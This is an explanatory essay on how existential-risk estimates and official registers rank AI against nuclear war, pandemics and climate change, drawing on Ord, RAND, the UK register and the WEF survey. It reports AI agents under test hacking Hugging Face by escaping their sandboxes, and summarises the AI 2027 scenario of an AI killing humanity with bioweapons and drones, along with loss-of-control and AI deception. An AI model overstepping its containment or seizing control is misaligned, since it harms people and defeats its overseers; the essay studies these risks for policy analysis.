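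In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. *Yann LeCun: AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, describes his argument that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly become powerful enough to rule over people.

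LeCun also said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so AI could speed up its own development if it makes new discoveries in those fields. This possibility weakens his argument that progress will stay gradual.

LeCun calls the year's incidents preventable and thinks many AI laboratories understand too little about cybersecurity. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint but called it one of the main reasons AI could do great harm. LeCun's explanation is not entirely reassuring, because laboratories that can't contain today's agents may also fail to contain more capable ones.

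### Weak evidence and low probability

Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim about evidence most carefully, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if further research could show that its true probability is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more measurements ruled that out. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of research would show that it can't happen. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, to be speculative.

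A speculative risk can still be larger than a well-understood one. Before later measurements, the estimated 2% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was a better reason to prepare than a well-understood 0.1% risk with the same consequences. If AI risk is speculative, that is a reason to do the research that could rule it out, but not a reason to rank it below nuclear war.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noticed that people who study existential risk worry most about the hazards that are hardest to analyse, and uses Ord's ranking as an example. Suppose ten hazards each start with a 10% chance of being real, and research can settle five of them. Most likely four or five of those will turn out to be harmless, while the five that nobody can study stay at 10% and so fill the top of the list. Their position partly reflects ignorance, but 10% is still the right estimate for each until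 somebody learns more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely. They reason that an organisation will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail those earlier tests. They see deliberate deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. Their argument does not cover the agents that hacked Hugging Face, since nobody had decided to trust them with access to the company's systems.

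In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also did not expect AI to do much better than skilled people at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* argues that these predictions have already proved false or soon will. Recent progress doesn't affect their view that nobody has a sound basis for a probability of AI catastrophe, because that view is about missing evidence rather than AI's abilities.

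The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objects to giving some risks less priority by classing them as speculative, and to the idea that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies would partly meet the second objection, because they favour defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection.

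Their treatment of biological weapons also affects AI's share. They argue that language models no more make bioterrorism an AI risk than online information makes it an internet risk, because the same controls on materials and equipment would stop it either way. A budget that followed this argument would count every AI-assisted pandemic under disease, as the immediate-cause rule does.

### Nuclear war and climate change

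Some specialists would rank existing nuclear arsenals first because governments have already used two nuclear weapons on cities and come close to using more. An AI catastrophe would require systems that don't exist yet to behave in ways nobody has seen.

This is a strong argument for ranking nuclear war first as a cause of mass death, but it supports only some of the steps that would lead to extinction. Leaders have ordered nuclear attacks and the bombs have destroyed cities, but there is no precedent for a nuclear war causing human extinction, and RAND's researchers doubted that even the world's entire stockpile could do it.

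In the tournament, the ranking of AI and nuclear war depends on which panel's estimates are used. The nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38%. A budget based on those two estimates would put nuclear war first even for extinction. Using the AI specialists' 3% instead of the superforecasters' figure would put AI first by a factor of more than five. Anyone who distrusts AI specialists because they chose a field they worry about has the same reason to distrust nuclear specialists.

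*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp and colleagues, calls for more study of the worst outcomes of climate change. It warns that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live with average annual temperatures above 29°C, which only about 30 million people experience now. The affected areas include parts of two nuclear-armed states. The paper gives no probability of extinction and doesn't claim that climate change should rank above AI.

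Their argument is a good reason not to treat a lack of research as evidence of safety. Climate change would still need a very large increase to rank first, because Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times as high and he now considers the climate risk lower than he did. Warming may matter more for the danger it adds to other hazards than for the risk listed under climate change itself. If extreme heat helped to start a nuclear war, for example, most estimates would count the deaths under war.

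### Urgency

Someone can accept a high estimate of AI risk and still want to spend money elsewhere. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) concluded that AI could pose extreme risks but that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. It relied partly on evidence that AI progress had slowed, which the past year has overturned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues, without relying on slow progress, that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of extinction has made the situation worse.

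Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety he was concerned that the effective altruism movement had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or perhaps billions, away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. The podcast's host put total spending on AI safety at about $180 million in 2024.

As a rough comparison, $180 million would save 36,000 people at $5,000 a life. The same spending on AI safety would save as many people alive today, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 220,000, which is only about 1% of Fodor's 0.05%. AI safety could therefore be a good use of money even if Fodor is right and AI ranks below nuclear war. The comparison's weak point is that nobody can measure whether the spending lowers the risk at all, whereas trials can show that a malaria programme saves lives. Thorstad's objection is strongest as a point about evidence, and a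 lower estimate of AI risk would add little to it.

### The case that AI dwarfs every other hazard

Others think the budgets put AI too low. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and thought most people could then die.

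Hubinger's figure is close to Ord's for AI, but Ord's covers a century rather than a decade. Ord's figure for nuclear war is about 0.01% per decade, so Hubinger's estimate for AI is 1,000 times as high. It is also about four times the chance per decade that the median nuclear specialist gave to nuclear weapons killing 10 million people. By Hubinger's estimate, AI would rank first for mass death as well as extinction.

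Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. A higher AI risk also lowers the value of work on other hazards. At Ord's 10% for AI, eliminating every other risk in his table would cut the total by about 7.8 percentage points. At 90%, it would cut the total by only 0.9 points, because in most cases AI would destroy humanity anyway.

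The *AI 2027* scenario illustrates why people with this view don't expect survivors. In one ending, an AI infects almost everyone with a dozen slow-acting biological weapons, triggers them all at once and sends drones to kill those who are left. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of the forecasts he has doubted since 2018.

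Critics question whether the people who build AI are the right ones to rank its risk. Marcus thinks Coxon can report what people inside the laboratories believe, but that he lacks the expertise for other parts of his message. Coxon's comparison with every other human activity also depends on estimates for war and disease, subjects on which AI researchers have no special knowledge. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists have hardly examined where the claims come from. Some people saw Hubinger's statement as marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he was leaving the company and accusing it of recklessness. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

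Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should treat preventing extinction from AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. By the superforecasters' estimates, about 1.9% of nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity would end in extinction. If only extinction matters, lowering the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point would offset a rise of about 50 points in the risk of such a war. If only deaths among people alive today matter, the same reduction would prevent about 80 million expected deaths. A rise of 1.6 points in the probability of a war between the United States and Russia that killed 5 billion people would cancel that gain.

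## Reading risk registers, the Global Risks Report and the Doomsday Clock

Governments and international bodies also publish rankings of danger, which seldom put AI first. A pandemic is among the most significant risks on Britain's official list for 2026. Respondents to the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked economic conflict between countries as the top risk for the next two years and extreme weather as the top risk for the next ten. These rankings differ from Ord's table and the tournament's medians mostly because of what the compilers chose to count, the period they covered, and which versions of a disaster they left out.

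### How the UK scores a disaster

A risk register is a government's list of serious risks, rated by likelihood and impact over a few years. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries, from floods and power cuts to terrorist attacks. Its main readers are emergency planners and businesses.

Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. The death tolls below, from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), illustrate each impact score. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including economic damage and disruption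 to essential services, and deaths are only part of one of them.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact, measured in deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 |

Officials discard the most extreme version of each risk before they score anything, which rules out human extinction. Even if extinction were scored, it would get the same impact score as a disaster that killed 1,001 people. Each step on the scale represents about five times as many deaths as the one before, so the scale would need six more steps to reach the UK's whole population of about 69 million.

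The lowest likelihood score has a similar problem, because it covers everything from just under 0.2% down to zero. The next table shows where some of Ord's estimates would fall on the British scale if the risk were spread evenly over the century.

| Hazard | Ord, over a century | Over five years | UK likelihood score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 10% | 0.53% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.17% | 1 |
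| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 1 |

The last three hazards would get the same score, although the first is more than 300 times as likely as the last. AI would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The register's own pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, scores 4 and 5. The government could therefore accept every number in Ord's table and still rank a pandemic above AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is equivalent to just over 5% in five years, which would give AI the same scores as the pandemic.

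The matrix can also rank a smaller danger above a much larger one. A 10% chance of an event that kills 1,100 people means 110 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of an event that kills everyone in the UK means 69,000. Yet the second event would rank three steps lower for likelihood and no higher for impact.

The pandemic score is still useful for drawing up a risk budget, because it can be combined with an estimate of existential risk to give a specific figure that others can dispute. A 5–25% chance every five years amounts to between one and six such pandemics a century. If Ord's estimate of 0.01% per century for natural pandemics is right, between one in 10,000 and one in 60,000 of them would be an existential catastrophe.

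### What the UK scenarios leave out

Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. They plot both on the same matrix, which therefore understates how likely attacks are compared with accidents. An attack with a 5% chance over two years would have a 12% chance over five at the same rate. An engineered pandemic could count as an accident or an attack, depending on whether somebody released the germ on purpose.

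The scores also cover mainly effects inside the UK, even when the disaster happens abroad, which lowers the ranking of nuclear war. The public register has an entry for nuclear miscalculation between countries other than the UK and its allies. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes this as one state misreading another's intentions and launching a nuclear strike. In the 2025 edition, its impact score was 4, the same as for heatwaves and coastal flooding. A war between India and Pakistan could fall under this entry, even though Xia and colleagues think it could cause famine abroad. The government also keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, so a risk's absence doesn't mean officials think it is small.

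Deciding which scenarios are plausible takes judgement, and Britain has misjudged this before. Until 2023 the government based the register's pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza. Covid spread in a similar way but was a different disease, and the government has since begun to use several varied scenarios where one would not be enough.

This method suits the register's purpose. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so the government builds stockpiles and response teams that would help whatever the cause. Planners need to know how bad a disaster might be, up to the point where they could no longer respond. No stockpile would help with an extinction, so they have little reason to use the register to distinguish a small chance of one from a tiny chance.

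### Where the UK puts AI

AI has no position on the matrix, so it can't rank first there, however dangerous officials think it is. The guide to the 2026 register separates acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK government said in 2025 that scoring by probability and impact works less well for such long-lasting problems. It covers them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which lists 26 risks in seven themes, including "use and capability" of AI.

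Some of AI's effects appear under other headings. Departments have to show how chronic risks feed into acute ones, so the guide notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks in 2026, including interference in British democracy and several cyber threats, and gave AI as one reason cyberattacks are spreading. Under the immediate-cause rule, a cyberattack that needed AI counts as a cyberattack, just as a flood made worse by climate change counts as a flood.

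The distinction between acute and chronic risks fits some AI dangers better than others. A gradual loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, closely matches the official definition of a chronic risk. A sudden takeover does not, because it would be a distinct event. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, made no commitment in his reply, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. He said that the government keeps all the entries under review and noted that AI is listed among the chronic risks. He also mentioned a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he said covers "the full spectrum of AI risks". The edition of the main register published that July still treated AI as chronic.

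Internal guidance on the classified assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires every scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and lists a lack of evidence among the reasons officials may be unable to assess a risk. An AI takeover might well be left out for that reason. Its absence would then mean that officials had too little evidence to score it, not that they judged it improbable.

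### The American assessment

The United States has come closer to an official study of extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. According to the AEI, a Washington think tank, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. This is narrower than Ord's definition and excludes a permanent dystopia. The Act defines "global catastrophic risk" much more loosely, as anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths.

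In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the unclassified research on the six hazards Congress had chosen and gave likelihoods where they thought it feasible.

| Hazard | What the assessment gives for likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | one every 10 million years or so |
| Supervolcanic eruption | one every 15,000 years or so |
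| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C |
| Nuclear war | published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemics | natural ones will increase; little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered germs |
| AI | "deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues' main chart plots each hazard by how far its effects would spread and how good the evidence is. They did not rank the hazards by size of risk, and one of their chapters has a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". A ranking would have been hard to defend, as the table shows. The range for nuclear war is so wide that its rank would depend on which estimate the analysts picked, and they had no range for AI. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

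The firmest figures are for supereruptions and large asteroid impacts, two natural hazards that Ord puts near the bottom of his table, and they can be used to check his estimates. One supereruption every 15,000 years means about a 0.67% chance per century. Ord gives supervolcanoes a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which implies that about one supereruption in 67 would cause one. The chance of an impact by one of the largest asteroids is 0.001% per century, and Ord's 0.0001% implies that about one such impact in ten would cause an existential catastrophe. The two sets of numbers are compatible, and the assumption that most supereruptions would leave enough survivors to recover fits the archaeological evidence from 74,000 years ago.

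Willis and colleagues' treatment of AI overlaps with that of the other hazards. They list its amplification of the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as its first consequence, then describe dangers of its own, including the disempowerment of humanity. They expect human activity to raise the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over the next decade, while the risks from natural hazards hold steady or decline. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change. RAND's later study of extinction examined the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone, and did not estimate how likely that was either.

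The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in each of the federal government's joint emergency plans, and for a national exercise to test it. AI will be hard to fit into such plans. Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent each hazard, soften its effects and help people recover. Their recovery measures for nuclear war include stockpiles of food and medicine, but they marked recovery as not applicable for AI because nobody knows what course a catastrophe would take. They recommend making plans for a hazard once the evidence about it is adequate, which could delay plans for AI, but they also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

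### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, bases its ranking on opinion. The World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025. They rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. These are some of the ranks, which the World Economic Forum gives in its key findings:

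| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Economic confrontation between countries | 1 | 19 |
| Armed conflict between states | 5 | 12 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |

AI rises 25 places between the two horizons, more than any other risk. The Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's dangers as fairly distant or think of them as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the first explanation is right, the jump resembles the shift in the tournament's forecasts, where AI overtook nuclear war as a cause of extinction somewhere between 2030 and 2050. If the second is right, AI's two-year rank is low partly because of how the survey labels risks. Respondents could have rated misinformation, which ranked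 second over two years, as severe because AI produces so much of it.

Ranks also exaggerate the size of the change. The average scores for all 33 risks fall within about three points of each other on the seven-point scale, so neighbouring risks are typically less than a tenth of a point apart. A rise of one point in AI's average score could move it past a dozen others.

Respondents to the same survey also had to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 4% chose AI, which put it eighth. AI ranked 30th for the two years to 2028 and fifth for the decade to 2036. The wording of the questions explains much of the difference. A worried minority can lift a risk up the list when respondents pick only one, while an average rating also includes the views of everyone who thinks the risk is minor.

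The percentages from that question are shares of respondents, not shares of total risk, although they add up to roughly 100%. If every respondent thought that armed conflict had a 25% chance of causing a crisis and AI had a 20% chance, all of them would choose armed conflict and AI would get 0%.

Nobody in the Forum's survey estimated the chance of extinction. The Forum counts as a global risk anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so a recession and a plague can be ranked on the same scale. This is how infectious disease can rank 27th on the Forum's two-year list while the British government counts a pandemic among the country's most significant risks. The survey question closest to existential risk was about the general outlook. For the next ten years, 19% of respondents chose the most pessimistic answer, "global catastrophic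 risks looming", without having to say which risks they meant.

### Reports without rankings

The Global Challenges Foundation, which put numbers on 12 risks in 2015, now publishes an annual report that describes risks and how countries might govern them. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) is organised around climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. In the nuclear chapter of its report for 2026, the Foundation (2025) argues that emerging technologies are fundamentally changing nuclear risk, which makes technology part of that risk rather than a separate one to rank against it. The Foundation's most recent figure for AI is still the 0–10% it published in 2015.

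*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), uses a literature review and a survey to identify hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes. Its list includes volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear winter. A hazard belongs on such a list if it could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that is. The list is useful for checking whether a budget omits a hazard, but it can't show which hazard should get the most money.

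### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Each year its Science and Security Board decides how close to set the clock to midnight, which represents a global catastrophe caused by humans. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. It cited hostility between the major powers, the coming expiry of New START, climate change, biological dangers such as mirror bacteria, and the spread of AI without enough control.

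The clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons, and the board added climate change in 2007. The board also added AI, both as a danger in its own right and as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by spreading false information or playing a role in military decisions. The board does not publish how much each danger contributed to the four-second change, so AI's share can't be worked out from the clock.

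The Doomsday Clock records how a group of experts judge the general direction of events, and its seconds are not a probability. In 1991, after the Cold War ended, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, 12 times as far away as it is now, but the board has never claimed that the danger is 12 times as great today. The clock stayed at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis because the crisis was over before the next setting. It can't rank one hazard against another, and comparing its settings across decades is risky because the dangers it covers have changed.

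### Putting extreme risks on a register

The MP's request for loss-of-control scenarios is the simplest proposal because it would add an entry without changing the method. The British rules already allow more than one scenario for a risk if the impacts would differ substantially or planners would have to prepare differently. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would meet both conditions, and only the rule against highly unlikely versions of a risk excludes it.

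Relaxing that rule would achieve little without a longer impact scale. With six more steps, an event that killed a tenth of the UK's population would score 10, and one that killed nearly everyone would score 11. Covid, which killed over 200,000 people in the UK, would score 8. Readers could then see that two risks now sharing the top score differ by a factor of thousands. Splitting the lowest likelihood band in the same way would separate Ord's estimates for engineered and natural pandemics.

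A longer horizon would affect AI more than most hazards. Without assuming any scenario, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, which would score 2 and 3 for likelihood. Assuming rapid AI progress, the same experts gave a 5% chance by 2050. That is on the boundary between 3 and 4, where the register's pandemic band begins.

The objection to scoring AI takeover is that official scores carry authority, and this one would be the kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor don't want policy to rest on. British officials already attach a confidence rating to every score and show the uncertainty as lines around the point on the matrix, so an AI entry could have very long lines. They could also publish the scenario without a score, as they do for the chronic risks, and say that the evidence is too thin to place it.

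Even if the risk from AI is as large as Ord thinks, a register of emergencies may be the wrong place for it, because an entry should be useful to emergency planners. They can prepare for a severe pandemic by storing protective equipment, but Willis and colleagues could not name any way to help people recover from an AI catastrophe. The measures they do list would be taken before a catastrophe by regulators and developers, such as monitoring systems after release, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to withdraw a system that goes wrong.
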